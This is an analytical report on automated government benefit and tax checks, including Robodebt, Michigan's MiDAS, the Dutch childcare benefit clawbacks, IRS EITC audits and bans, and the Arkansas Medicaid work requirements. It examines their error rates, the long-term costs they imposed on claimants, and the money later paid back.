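Complaints went first to DHS, and also to community legal centres, members of Parliament and the Commonwealth Ombudsman. A person who lost an internal review could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Shorten, a minister, told Parliament in *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission* that from 2016 onwards the tribunal had made a series of decisions questioning the legal basis for averaging. The best known came in 2017 from Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal.

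DHS did not appeal against Carney's decisions or the similar ones that followed, but it kept averaging, according to The Canberra Times' account of the Commission's findings in *Like reading your own obituary*. In the Commission's words, DHS "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions". A claimant who won could escape her own debt, but the ruling did not help others whose debts rested on the same false calculation.

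DHS could do this because the tribunal did not publish its first-tier welfare decisions. An appeal to the second tier would have made the cases public, along with any ruling on averaging. By accepting each defeat, DHS kept other claimants and their lawyers from seeing how many cases it had lost. The Commission found that this had shielded the Department of Social Services from bad publicity.

DHS lost little money by accepting a defeat in the first tier. The government wrongly recovered A$751 million from 381,000 people, or about A$2,000 each, according to SBS's *Victim of bungled robodebt scheme says she's 'furious' with the government's response*, so a defeat cost DHS one debt of roughly that size. A public ruling against averaging would have put the whole programme at risk. Whether or not officials reasoned this way, an agency that expects to lose on a point affecting everybody has good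 reason not to appeal. Posner hoped that court review would restrain agencies that tolerate too many wrongful findings, but in this case the agency ignored the result of a review that had worked.

DHS could also lose appeals without its results looking worse, because cancelling one debt barely changes a total of debts raised and money recovered. An unlawful debt adds as much to that total as a lawful one until somebody overturns it. In its response to the Commission, the Australian Government said that most of the people affected were targeted after early 2017, when the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were already apparent. If DHS had applied the tribunal's reasoning to everybody at that point, it would have spared more than half of the people Robodebt eventually pursued.

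### What Australia paid back

In November 2019, the government conceded in a Federal Court case brought by the claimant Deanna Amato that an averaged debt was unlawful. A class action began the same month. A year later the government agreed to refund A$751 million in debts and pay A$112 million in interest, according to The Conversation. The interest was about 15 per cent of the refunds. The A$1.2 billion figure often given for this first settlement also counts debts that the government cancelled before collecting them.

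The Royal Commission then uncovered evidence that the first settlement did not reflect, and the claimants' lawyers appealed in September 2024. The government agreed to a second settlement in September 2025. It is worth up to A$548.5 million, according to the *Notice of proposed settlement* (2025) from Services Australia, the agency that succeeded DHS. Of this, A$475 million is compensation, up to A$13.5 million is for the claimants' legal costs and up to A$60 million is for running the settlement. The Federal Court approved the settlement on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

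According to SBS, about 125,000 people had registered for a share of the A$475 million. That averages A$3,800 each, but they may receive less if part of the money goes to Omni Bridgeway, a litigation funder that joined the claimants in asking the court to divide it up.

The A$751 million was a transfer from claimants to the government and back. The interest and the second settlement added A$660.5 million of public money. Up to A$73.5 million of this is a resource cost, because it pays for lawyers and administrators. The rest is another transfer, but it compensates people for losses they had already suffered, including years without money that was theirs. Neither settlement pays the legal centres that helped people or the tribunal that heard their appeals. SBS also lists hunger and deaths by suicide, which money can't repair, among the consequences of Robodebt.

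### Michigan turned an average into a fraud finding

Michigan started using MiDAS in October 2013. The system cost US$47 million, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) says the system was meant to improve efficiency, reduce fraud and raise revenue, and the state laid off many of the staff who had processed claims by hand.

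MiDAS made much the same mistake as Robodebt, averaging earnings over a quarter instead of a year. Suppose a worker earns US$6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter and then loses her job. Averaging gives her US$500 a week, including for the eight weeks in which she truthfully reported no earnings. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's own review later found that it had averaged quarterly wages in 72 per cent of one large group of fraud findings that it reversed (*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017).

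Robodebt treated this kind of mismatch as a debt, but MiDAS treated it as possible fraud and sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account she had stopped using when her benefits ended. If she did not answer within ten days, the system could find her guilty of fraud by default. Michigan law then allowed a penalty of up to four times the overpayment, plus interest at 12 per cent a year. If the worker in the example had received US$300 in each of her eight weeks without work, she could owe US$2,400 in benefits and US$9,600 in penalties, or US$12,000 before interest. The state could take this from her wages and her state and federal tax refunds.

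Some errors had a more ordinary technical cause. Records that the Detroit Free Press obtained, and Government Technology republished, pointed to a major fault in how MiDAS imported data. The system often accused people without all the information it needed.

The agency's fund for penalties and interest grew from US$3 million to more than US$69 million in about a year. This looked like success for an agency that was supposed to raise revenue. In the first section's model, an agency gains b from each payment it wrongly stops. The gain in Michigan was much larger than the benefit, because penalties could turn a false overpayment of US$2,400 into US$12,000 of revenue.

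Claimants complained to the agency and to legal clinics. Those who knew about a finding in time could appeal to an administrative law judge, but many did not know. Michigan's state auditor found in 2016 that the agency had failed to give proper notice in 2014, which kept people from appealing in time (Open Minds, *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud*, 2017). Bad notices hid the agency's mistakes and saved it the money that more appeals would have cost.

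### Which cases the 93 per cent describes

A state review at the end of 2016 found that 93 per cent of the MiDAS fraud findings it checked did not hold up. This is the best-known figure about MiDAS, but it covers only some of the cases, as Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) noted at the time. MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between October 2013 and August 2015. The state reviewed 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The computer had decided the reviewed cases without any staff involvement, so the 93 per cent applies only to fully automatic fraud findings.

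The agency then began reviewing about 28,000 cases that the computer had identified but staff had also worked on. By May 2017 it had reviewed 14,454 of these and overturned 6,872, or 47.5 per cent. Across both reviews, it overturned 27,837 of 36,881 cases, or 75 per cent. If 47.5 per cent of the remaining staff cases were also overturned, the rate for both groups would have been about 68 per cent. Later counts of about 40,000 people wrongly accused, out of more than 60,000 fraud findings, also come to roughly two-thirds.

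The lower error rate for staff cases suggests that human involvement helped, but doesn't show how much, since staff may have received the cases with stronger evidence of fraud. Nearly half of the findings that staff worked on were still wrong.

A reversal also did not always mean that the person was owed a full refund. Someone who misreported a week's pay by accident might have to return that week's benefit without having committed fraud. The 93 per cent figure measures how often the fraud accusation, and therefore the penalty, was wrong. The state auditor's separate figure of 92 per cent comes from appeals, in which judges upheld only 8 per cent of the fraud findings. It covers only people who had learned of the finding and challenged it.

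### The Bauserman case and Michigan's bill

Grant Bauserman, whose tax refunds the state had seized, sued the agency with two other claimants in 2015. An appeals court ruled in 2017 that they had missed Michigan's six-month deadline for such claims, which it counted from the notices accusing them of fraud. The Michigan Supreme Court reversed that ruling in 2019, holding that the six months began when the state took a person's money, so Bauserman had sued in time. In 2022 it ruled four to three that people could seek damages from the state for violations of their right to due process under the state constitution. Later that year, the state agreed to pay US$20 million.

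The Ford School notes that the claimants waited nearly nine years for this settlement. By August 2017 the agency had separately refunded about US$21 million. The settlement and refunds total US$41 million, less than the penalty fund had gained in about a year. The settlement is also a poor measure of what people lost. Split among all 40,000 people accused, it would come to US$500 each, and it did not cover all of them. It came too late for anyone who had already lost a home or gone into debt because their wages were garnished.

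Michigan stopped making fully automatic fraud findings in August 2015. Around 2022 it chose Deloitte to replace MiDAS under a US$78 million contract, according to Bridge Michigan. At most part of that cost is due to the false accusations, because the state would eventually have had to replace a 2013 system anyway.

### A small gap in the paperwork, a year's childcare benefit lost

Dutch parents received childcare benefit in advance and paid part of the cost themselves. After the year ended, the tax authority's benefits office could ask them to prove what they had paid. If a parent could not show that she had paid her full share, the office usually treated her as entitled to nothing for that year. Missing details in a contract with a childminder could have the same result.

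Suppose childcare costs €12,000 a year. The office advances €10,000 and the parent must pay €2,000, but she has proof of only €1,500. A proportionate rule would reduce her benefit by the unproven share of the cost:

10,000 × (500 ÷ 12,000) = about €417

The office would instead reclaim all €10,000, 24 times as much. Few families who needed help with childcare could repay that at once. If the office labelled a parent's conduct as intent or gross negligence, it also refused her a personal repayment plan. It used the same label on people who received rent and healthcare benefits. By the end of 2025, about 4,800 of them had been compensated for wrongful labelling, according to the progress report on Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's official publications site.

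From 2013 the benefits office also used a self-learning risk model to score applications. Staff checked the highest-scoring applications but could not see what had produced the scores. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and the Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that the office's use of nationality was discriminatory. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has since decided 31 individual complaints against the office. It found indirect discrimination in 27, direct discrimination in one and no racial discrimination in three.

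Parents could also come under suspicion without the model. Fraud teams investigated whole childcare agencies and stopped payments to the parents who used them, assuming that if an agency was suspect, its customers were too. The government expected the money recovered to cover the cost of the additional fraud work, which made reclaiming the full benefit look like a better result than reclaiming a proportionate amount.

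### The courts that upheld the clawbacks

Parents first filed objections with the benefits office, then appealed to the district courts and finally to the Council of State, the highest general administrative court in the Netherlands. For years the Council read the law as requiring the office to reclaim the full amount, so the office kept winning. In October 2019 the Council changed its interpretation and allowed proportionate reductions. In 2021 it acknowledged that it had kept to the strict reading for too long.

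Unlike DHS, the Dutch office had the support of the courts. An evaluation that measured accuracy by lost appeals would have found few errors, because the judges applied the same harsh rule as the office. The rulings probably also discouraged other parents from appealing, because their lawyers could tell them they were likely to lose.

In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the office, wrote a memo arguing that parents affected by one of the group investigations deserved compensation, but her managers did not follow her advice. A parliamentary inquiry in December 2020 blamed the government, Parliament and the courts, and the cabinet resigned the following month. Palmen is now state secretary, the government minister responsible for the recovery operation.

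### The Dutch recovery operation

Compensating Dutch parents had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of government answers to the lower house of Parliament. The money came from general government funds. In March 2026 the government still expected the whole operation to cost no more than €11.6 billion. Some documents give €11.3 billion because they leave out money that went unspent in 2025. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Eerste suppletoire begroting 2026* (2026) added €389.5 million of that money back.

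By October the budget was heading towards €12 billion, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*. Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reports that the government hoped to finish paying financial compensation by the end of 2027 but was likely to miss that date, and that Palmen told MPs each year's delay would cost about €200 million.

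A total of €11.6 billion works out to about €265,000 for each of the 43,753 parents the government had recognised as victims by the end of 2025. The parents received much less, about €40,400 on average after a full assessment. Some of the difference is further compensation for lost income, ill health and other damage, which averaged €76,000 in about 1,700 settlements through one of the routes for claiming it. The government has also paid 115,368 children around €7,000 each, or €0.8 billion in all, and public bodies have written off €1.06 billion in debts.

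Administration also takes about a quarter of the €4.3 billion budgeted from 2026 onwards, or €1.1 billion. Judging by annual staff counts, the main recovery organisation used roughly 8,000 years of full-time work between January 2021 and January 2026. The country would have avoided these resource costs if the benefits office had reclaimed only what parents owed.

The recovery operation has created failure demand of its own. Judges gave it a deadline for a decision 17,937 times, and it missed 14,083 of those deadlines, or 79 per cent. Parents can claim penalty payments when this happens. A subsidised legal aid scheme had matched 19,446 parents with lawyers by January 2026, but only 254 lawyers were taking part, or about 77 parents per lawyer. Local councils had drawn up 23,675 support plans by the end of 2024 for families who needed help with housing, debt or health.

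The compensation scheme has also made errors in both directions. A quick first test missed 14,805 parents whom the full assessment later accepted. Officials close to the assessments told the newspaper NRC that at least 20,000 parents had wrongly received €30,000 or more, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). That would be nearly half of the recognised victims and at least €600 million. The government does not plan to reclaim the money.

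If NRC's sources are right, part of the Dutch compensation bill came from how the scheme was designed. The government had promised every recognised parent at least €30,000, and about 60 per cent received exactly that after their full assessment, whether their own loss was larger or smaller. This got money to parents without a long argument over receipts, which had caused the original trouble, but it means the total paid does not measure the harm.

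The Dutch state's bill could still rise. On 25 November 2026, a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of an affected parent. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) put questions about the ruling to the government on 3 December in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*. The recovery operation has recognised 122,715 children, and its existing scheme pays each of them at most €10,000.

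### Harm from software and harm from the rules

It is tempting to blame the software for all of this, but in each case much of the harm came from rules that staff could have applied by hand. Let N be the number of entitled people whom a scheme checks, q the chance that a check wrongly goes against one of them, and L the average loss when it does. The total harm is then

N × q × L

In Australia, automation mainly increased N. DHS looked into about 20,000 income mismatches a year before Robodebt and about 20,000 a week at the scheme's peak. The high q came from an unlawful policy decision to treat an average as proof of a debt. The same software could have passed the mismatches to staff, who would have asked employers for the missing payslips.

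Michigan's software deserves more of the blame, since the faulty data imports raised q directly. But averaging and the rule that silence could count as fraud also raised q, and the legislature's penalty made L up to five times as large. The 47.5 per cent reversal rate among staff cases shows that adding staff without changing those rules would not have solved the problem.

In the Netherlands, the courts read the law as setting L at a whole year's benefit. The risk model contributed to discrimination by influencing which parents were included in N. A perfectly fair model, or a random draw, would have spread the clawbacks differently, but the parents it selected could still have lost the whole year's benefit. In the example with €500 of missing receipts, a proportionate rule would have cut the loss by 96 per cent without any change to the model. Testing only the model for bias would have revealed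 a real injustice but missed the rule that made parents' losses so large.

The table lists the promised savings and the later costs. The cost totals are not directly comparable because the Dutch total includes the cost of administering the recovery operation, while the Michigan total covers only refunds and the settlement. None of the totals includes unpaid time or uncompensated hardship.

| Scheme | Promised savings | Eventual cost | Who paid | Source and date of cost |
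|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, 2015–19 | A$1.7 billion over five years from a wider package (federal budget, May 2015) | A$751 million in refunds, A$112 million in interest and up to A$548.5 million for the second settlement | Claimants first, then the federal government | The Conversation for the 2020 agreement; Services Australia for the second, November 2025 |
| MiDAS fraud findings, 2013–15 | Greater efficiency, less fraud and more revenue, with no sum attached | About US$21 million in refunds and a US$20 million settlement | Claimants first, then the state of Michigan | Agency refunds to August 2017; Ford School for the settlement, August 2024 |
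| Dutch childcare benefit clawbacks, to 2019 | Extra fraud work was to pay for itself, with no sum attached | €6.9 billion by the end of 2025; up to €11.6 billion expected in March 2026, and heading towards €12 billion by October | Parents and children first, then the national budget | Tweede Kamer, March 2026; NPO Radio 1, October 2026 |

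## How do automated tax and benefit checks go on costing people in later years?

Robodebt, MiDAS and the Dutch clawbacks did harm for years because nobody stopped them, but a single decision can also cost a person money for years after the agency has closed the case. In the US, a worker who does not answer a letter about a tax credit can lose the credit for that year, face extra paperwork to claim it again, and sometimes be barred from claiming it for two more years. Arkansas used a shorter lockout in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

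### Refund holds

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax agency, pays many low-income families a yearly tax refund of thousands of dollars. Before paying, it runs the return through automated fraud filters. One set looks for identity theft, in which a thief files a return in somebody else's name. Another looks for invented wages or tax deductions, which the IRS then checks against employers' records. If a filter flags the return, the IRS holds the refund.

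The latest figures come from the *Objectives Report to Congress* (2026) by the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office inside the IRS that helps people with tax problems. Between January and mid-April 2026, the identity theft filters stopped 2.6 million returns. By then the IRS had released about 1.2 million of the refunds, including 887,000 after taxpayers proved their identity, and had confirmed 59,000 thefts. At least 44 per cent of the flagged returns were therefore probably genuine. The true share could be much higher, but many of the unresolved returns may have been false, because a thief has little reason to reply to the IRS.

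The IRS sends people who must verify their identity one letter explaining how to do it. Its phone line for them received 2.4 million calls during the filing season, and staff answered 19 per cent, after an average wait of 20 minutes. Together, the callers who got through spent about 153,000 hours on hold. The IRS tracks waiting times as a measure of service, but no budget includes the time callers spend on hold.

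In 2026 the IRS lowered its target for answering calls on its main phone lines so that staff could deal with more paperwork, as the Advocate had recommended. Staff then spent about 700,000 fewer hours waiting for calls. But the average hold time rose from three minutes to eight, which added roughly 470,000 hours of waiting for callers who got through, and staff answered two million fewer calls. The change may still have been worthwhile, but an evaluation that counted only staff time would have made it look much better than it was.

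Most refund holds end within weeks or months, but more than 500,000 victims of identity theft were waiting far longer because the IRS took about 20 months on average to resolve such cases. These delays usually begin because a thief filed first, not because a filter was faulty, but they also continue well past the end of a one-year evaluation.

### Audits by post

An audit can take away a credit altogether. The IRS pays the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) to low-paid workers, even those who owe no income tax, and pays more to those with children. Claimants judge their own eligibility, using rules that fill a 38-page guide. A child must meet tests of age, relationship and residence, which can be hard to apply if parents live apart or several generations share a home. Between 2006 and 2022, the government's estimates of the share of EITC money claimed in error ranged from 23 to 32 per cent.

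Guyton, Leibel and colleagues (2023), in *The Effects of EITC Correspondence Audits on Low-Income Earners*, describe how the IRS chooses which claims for the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) to audit by post. Most of these researchers worked for the IRS or the Treasury and had access to the IRS's secret selection data. Software compares every return that claims children for the credit with outside records and the person's filing history. A return that breaks certain rules gets a risk score, which is one of the factors the IRS uses to select returns for audit. Between 2008 and 2015, 78 per cent of EITC returns received no score and could not be selected. The IRS once carried out about 500,000 of these audits a year, but the number had fallen to about 350,000 by 2017 and has dropped further since.

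The IRS usually sends the first letter four to eight weeks after the person files. In it, the IRS asks for evidence such as a birth certificate or school records, allows 30 days for a reply, and explains that the refund is on hold. If the person never replies, the IRS sends more letters and closes the audit after about six months. It then sends a formal notice, and the person has 90 days to petition the US Tax Court.

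No single examiner handles an audit conducted by post. Callers reach a general phone line, where the person who answers usually has no responsibility for the audit, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Correspondence Audits* (2021). Some people do not realise they have been audited. Procedurally Taxing's *How Did We Get Here?* cites a study in which only 40 per cent of self-employed people audited by post remembered the audit, compared with almost 80 per cent of those audited at an IRS office.

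Guyton and colleagues studied about 510,000 postal audits. More than 90 per cent ended with the person losing the whole credit. That rate does not show that the audits were well targeted, because about 11 per cent of the letters never reached the taxpayer and about another 42 per cent got no reply. Only about 15 per cent of the people audited signed to agree that they should lose the credit, while about 8 per cent proved their claims and kept all of it. Most of the others sent something that did not satisfy the IRS, then let the decision stand without signing.

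Like HMRC with its child benefit checks, the IRS cannot tell how many of the people who did not reply were entitled. But it had good reason to doubt many of the claims, because fewer than half of the people who reported wages and no self-employment income had a wage form from an employer.

### Who counts the later work?

A person who loses the credit may call the IRS, ask it to reconsider the closed audit, seek help from the Taxpayer Advocate Service (TAS) or go to the Tax Court. TAS warns that postal audits create extra work at each of these stages. Its *Study of Tax Court Cases in Which the IRS Conceded the Taxpayer* examined a random sample of EITC disputes that the IRS conceded after people went to court. It explains that people often recover some or all of the credit when the IRS looks at a claim again. By then, increasingly well-paid staff have handled the case, and the IRS may owe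 interest on the late refund.

Unlike the British benefits agency, the IRS itself pays for much of the later stages of a postal audit, including the phone staff, the reconsideration, the IRS's lawyers and the Taxpayer Advocate's office. The Tax Court is a separate body, and taxpayers and the clinics that help them pay their own costs. Even so, the IRS does not appear to have published a cost per postal audit that includes any of these later stages.

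The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined IRS audits closed between 1992 and 1997. GAO's *Tax Administration* found that the IRS's performance measures left out some of the revenue and some of the costs that audits produced. The IRS reported the extra tax that its auditors recommended, although it never assessed some of that tax and never collected some of the rest. GAO's *IRS Correspondence Audits* (2014) reported that the IRS itself was concerned that audits by mail might be creating unnecessary costs.

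The IRS has defended its correspondence audits as efficient. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Correspondence Audits* records that the IRS rejected a proposal to assign a named examiner to each person who replies. The IRS has helped create an online tool that shows people which documents they need, but the Taxpayer Advocate Service replied that they still need personal contact. Assigning named examiners would cost more at the start, but nobody can tell whether it would save money overall without figures for the later stages.

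Some losses become permanent because a deadline passes. When the IRS rejects a claim for a refund, the taxpayer generally has two years to sue. An appeal within the IRS doesn't extend that deadline, and in 2025 these appeals took 337 days on average, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service. After two years, the law forbids the IRS to pay even a valid claim unless both sides have agreed to extend the deadline. The IRS sent about 637,000 full or partial rejections in 2025, and for most kinds of claim it doesn't warn people that the deadline is approaching.

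### What audited people claimed in later years

The IRS chooses whom to audit partly by risk, so comparing audited people with everybody else would be misleading. Guyton and colleagues used the fact that selection is also partly luck. For example, the number of returns arriving varies during the filing season, so the IRS may audit one return and pass over another with a similar score. The researchers grouped returns by the IRS's own selection variables and kept only the groups that contained both audited and unaudited returns, which left about 510,000 audited returns and 981,000 unaudited ones.

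The researchers then weighted the returns to make the two sets comparable. A return with an estimated probability p of being selected counted 1/p times if the IRS audited it and 1/(1 − p) times if not. When p is 0.8, an audited return counts 1.25 times and an unaudited one counts five times, which makes up for the shortage of unaudited returns at that probability. Finally, they subtracted any average difference between the two sets in the four years before the audit.

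A year after selection, about 65 per cent of the unaudited people claimed the EITC. The rate among audited people was about 30 percentage points lower. Many had stopped filing tax returns altogether, with filing down 22 points among the self-employed and 15 points among wage earners. Their refunds stayed lower for at least seven years:

| Years after audit | Average fall in refund, self-employed | Average fall in refund, wage earners |
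|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,682 | $1,829 |
| 2 | $1,082 | $1,425 |
| 3 | $744 | $1,104 |
| 4 | $560 | $820 |
| 5 | $495 | $699 |
| 6 | $362 | $575 |
| 7 | $319 | $450 |
| Total | about $5,200 | about $6,900 |

Roughly 70 per cent of the fall came after the first year. The totals exclude the credit at stake in the audit itself, which averaged about $4,200 for the self-employed and $3,500 for wage earners.

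Some people who stopped claiming after an audit must have learned that they did not qualify and rightly stopped, which is what the IRS wants. Others may have been entitled but too confused or worried to try again. The study cannot separate the two groups, so it does not show that each audit cost an entitled person $5,000 or more, but some of its other results suggest that the second group exists.

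People whose audit letters never arrived cut their claims almost as sharply as people who received them. They can hardly have learned the rules from the letters, but losing the refund may have discouraged them from claiming again. The taxpayers most likely to be selected for audit, presumably those the IRS considered riskiest, were also the most likely to keep claiming. If the risk scores are accurate, the audits had the least effect on the people the IRS most wanted to deter.

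The researchers also found that people who had proved their claims became less likely to claim again, by 9 percentage points for the self-employed and 7 for wage earners. This would be the clearest sign of harm, but it is less certain than the main result. In a wider sample that included the highest-risk returns, the self-employed became only 2 points less likely to claim, and wage earners became 5 points more likely.

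Some of the missing money also went to other people. A year after the audit, children from audited returns were 7 or 8 percentage points more likely to appear on someone else's return. EITC claims for those children fell by about 19 or 20 points, instead of 30, when claims by anyone are counted. Some of these new claims may have been correct, for example if the child lived with the other parent.

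The average loss to entitled people could still be substantial. If a fifth of the missing refunds were money that people should have received, each audit cost them between $1,000 and $1,400 over the next seven years. Nobody knows whether the true share is higher or lower.

### Two-year and ten-year bans

Most people who lose the EITC in an audit can claim it again the next year if they complete an extra form showing that they qualify. The IRS can also ban people from claiming it, for two years if they recklessly or intentionally disregarded the rules and for ten years if they committed fraud. The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2024) describes these bans as unique in US tax law because they apply even to people who would otherwise qualify.

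When the IRS bans someone from claiming a credit, it normally proposes the ban during an audit, and its procedures usually require a manager to approve it in writing. But its systems also impose some two-year EITC bans automatically, and it has extended this practice to part of the child tax credit, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service (2024). The Advocate opposes all automatic bans because the law requires a finding about how the person behaved. Even when a mismatch between two records shows that a claim was wrong, it cannot show whether the claimant was reckless or confused.

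A ban is also hard to challenge. The person can ask the IRS to reconsider, and the Tax Court can review the extra tax the IRS demands. But according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service, it is unclear whether the court can decide if the ban itself was proper.

The IRS imposed about 5,500 two-year bans in 2011. In about 2,100 of them (38 per cent), the person had not replied or the post had come back undelivered, according to an article on the Legal Aid Society of Cleveland's website. The IRS's own lawyers had advised in 2002 that failing to reply was not enough to justify a ban, so the Advocate counted all 2,100 as improper. The 38 per cent measures how often the IRS lacked proper grounds, not how many people were entitled to the credit. *Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC)* (Byrnes, 2014) reports that people who would have qualified during the ban lost more than $4,600 on average over the two years.

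A newer review suggests that the safeguards were still weak. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Study of the Two-Year Bans on the Earned Income Tax Credit* (2024) examined 352 bans from late 2021 to mid-2023. In 76 per cent of them the IRS had not obtained the manager's approval it required, and in 81 per cent it had not adequately explained the ban. Those affected lost about $4,100 for each year of the ban. When the Taxpayer Advocate Service recommended closer checks, the IRS replied that supervisors already had to review the whole file. The Taxpayer Advocate Service answered that managers had done so in only 24 per cent of the cases that were not automatic.

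The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) has criticised the IRS for using bans and similar powers too little. The IRS estimated that a quarter of Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) payments in 2018, or $18.4 billion, were improper. A ban can stop someone from making the same false claim again without the IRS paying for another audit.

A ban should be compared with requiring the extra form, not with having no check at all. Let x be the chance that a banned person would make a false claim that the form would fail to stop, and y the chance that they would be entitled to the credit. If the credit is worth C, each year of a person's ban saves the government x × C in false payments and costs entitled people y × C, on average. If both amounts count equally, dollar for dollar, the ban is worthwhile only if x is larger than y, unless it also deters other people or saves a lot of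 staff time. TIGTA had previously found that the IRS did not always check the eligibility of people who should have proved it again. Checking reliably would lower x and weaken the case for bans.

### How a $3,000 denial becomes a $9,000 loss

Suppose Luis, a delivery driver, is entitled to a $3,000 credit because his daughter lives with him. The IRS sends its audit letters to his old address, denies the credit when he doesn't reply, and wrongly adds a two-year ban. His pay and family stay the same, so he would have qualified in both of the following years. His loss is:

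credit denied in the audit: $3,000

first year of the ban: $3,000

second year of the ban: $3,000

total: $9,000

An evaluation that stops after one year counts only a third of the $9,000 loss. A longer one could still mistake the loss for a gain if it used only the IRS's records, which show the $9,000 as money saved. How many years to count is partly a matter of judgement, but an evaluation should at least cover the ban.

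Not everybody would have stayed eligible like Luis, since children grow up and pay changes. Let s₁ and s₂ be the chances that a person still qualifies in the first and second years of the ban. The expected loss is then

C × (1 + s₁ + s₂)

Among unaudited people in Guyton and colleagues' study, about 65 per cent claimed the credit one year later and 53 per cent two years later. With these rates as a rough guide, the expected loss is $3,000 × (1 + 0.65 + 0.53), or about $6,500. A one-year evaluation would measure a little under half of that loss.

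Luis may also keep losing money after the ban ends. He will have to complete the extra form before he can claim again, and because some tax software does not support it, he may have to file on paper. If this puts him off claiming for one more year, his loss rises to $12,000.

### Arkansas's lockout in 2018

In June 2018, Arkansas became the first US state to require some adults to work to keep Medicaid. People aged 30 to 49 had to complete 80 hours a month of work or other approved activities unless they were exempt. The state matched its records to exempt some people automatically, and the others had to report their hours every month. Anyone who fell short or failed to report for three months lost coverage until the end of the calendar year.

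About 18,000 people lost coverage before a federal judge halted the Medicaid work requirement the next spring. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Pain But No Gain* reports that this was a quarter of those subject to the rule. The Center, a think tank that opposes work requirements, argues that most people on Medicaid already work or would qualify for an exemption.

The first people locked out for missing three reports lost coverage at the start of September and could apply again for January, four months later. But the Center found that very few of those removed regained coverage the following year. Some may have found other insurance or no longer qualified. Others may not have known they could return or may have given up, as some EITC claimants seem to do after an audit.

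Researchers led by Benjamin Sommers of Harvard were the first to study the policy. According to the Commonwealth Fund, which supported the work, they compared Arkansans aged 30 to 49 with younger and older adults, whom the rule did not cover, and with people in three other states. This helps separate the rule's effect from other changes in Arkansas or among people of that age. They found no increase in employment, according to Axios' *Medicaid work rules coming nationwide, echoing Arkansas rollout* (2025).

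A follow-up, *Medicaid Work Requirements In Arkansas* (2020), surveyed 2,706 low-income adults by telephone in Arkansas and three comparison states in late 2019, and again found no evidence that the policy had increased work. Among people aged 30 to 49 who had lost coverage, almost half had serious trouble paying off medical debt, more than 55 per cent had delayed care because of the cost, and almost two-thirds had delayed taking medicines. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families reports these results in *More Evidence Medicaid Work Requirements Don't Actually Work* (2020).

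*Comments from Richard Besser, MD, on Medicaid Work Requirements Interim Final Rule* (Besser, 2026) reports a median medical debt of $1,001 for people who had lost coverage and zero for those who had kept it. The mean was higher, at over $2,200, probably because a few people had very large bills. Losing coverage may not explain the whole difference, since an illness can lead both to a missed report and to a medical bill. Unpaid debt becomes a cost to a hospital or doctor, which the state's Medicaid budget does not show.

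*The Impact of Arkansas Medicaid Work Requirements on Coverage and Employment* (2025) tested the coverage result with national survey data. Between 2016 and 2019, the uninsured share of Arkansans aged 30 to 49 rose by 7.3 percentage points, from 22.6 to 29.9 per cent. The study linked 4.4 points of this rise to the work requirement, so a before-and-after comparison would have overstated the effect by two-thirds. The effect was 7.4 points among people below the poverty line. The study found no change in coverage for people outside the affected ages or likely to be exempt, which makes other causes within Arkansas less likely. The estimated effect on employment was slightly negative and not statistically significant.

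The Paragon Health Institute, a think tank that favours work requirements, found no significant change in health. This finding weighs against claims of a large, rapid decline in health across the state. It does not rule out harm to the people who lost coverage, because they were a small part of the population and the policy lasted less than a year.

### The Medicaid rules due in January 2027

A federal law passed in July 2025 requires a similar policy in most of the country by January 2027. In states that have extended Medicaid to people just above the poverty line, many adults aged 19 to 64 must generally show 80 hours a month of work, study or volunteering, or earn an equivalent amount. States must recheck their eligibility at least twice a year. The policy exempts groups such as disabled people and parents of young children. The law gives states US$200 million to set this up, according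 to Axios.

States must first try to confirm that a person qualifies from data they can already obtain, such as wage records. If the data don't settle this, the state sends a notice giving the person 30 days to prove that they meet the requirement or are exempt, and those who don't lose coverage. *Assessing Potential Coverage Losses among Medicaid Expansion Adults*, a projection made before the law passed, warned that states would probably differ in how well they could run automatic checks. Two people with the same job could therefore face different risks of losing coverage, depending on their state's records. People with cash or self-employed work may have to supply the most proof, because employers' wage records often omit such work.

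People can reapply at once, because the law has no fixed lockout like the one in Arkansas. But they must show that they met the requirement for at least one month before applying, and states may ask for up to three. People who lose Medicaid for failing the work rule also cannot get the federal subsidy for private insurance, so one wrong decision can leave someone who cannot afford the full price without access to either.

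Repeated checks also give errors more chances to occur. Suppose each check wrongly removes 2 per cent of the entitled people who are still enrolled, and none of them return. After one check, 2 per cent have lost coverage. After three years, or six checks, the share is

1 − 0.98⁶ = about 11 per cent

The real share would be lower if some people regained coverage, but Arkansas's experience suggests that states should not assume they will. If a state reported only the error rate of each check, the figure would be 2 per cent every time.

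The federal government expects the policy to have benefits too. Besser, who criticises the rule on behalf of the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a health charity, writes that officials appear to have relied on a government brief estimating that work requirements could lift 1.6 to 2.9 million people out of poverty. Two former directors of the office that produced the brief have said the estimate rests on "completely unrealistic assumptions". Reducing poverty that much would presumably require many people to work more, and none of the three studies of employment in Arkansas found that people there did.

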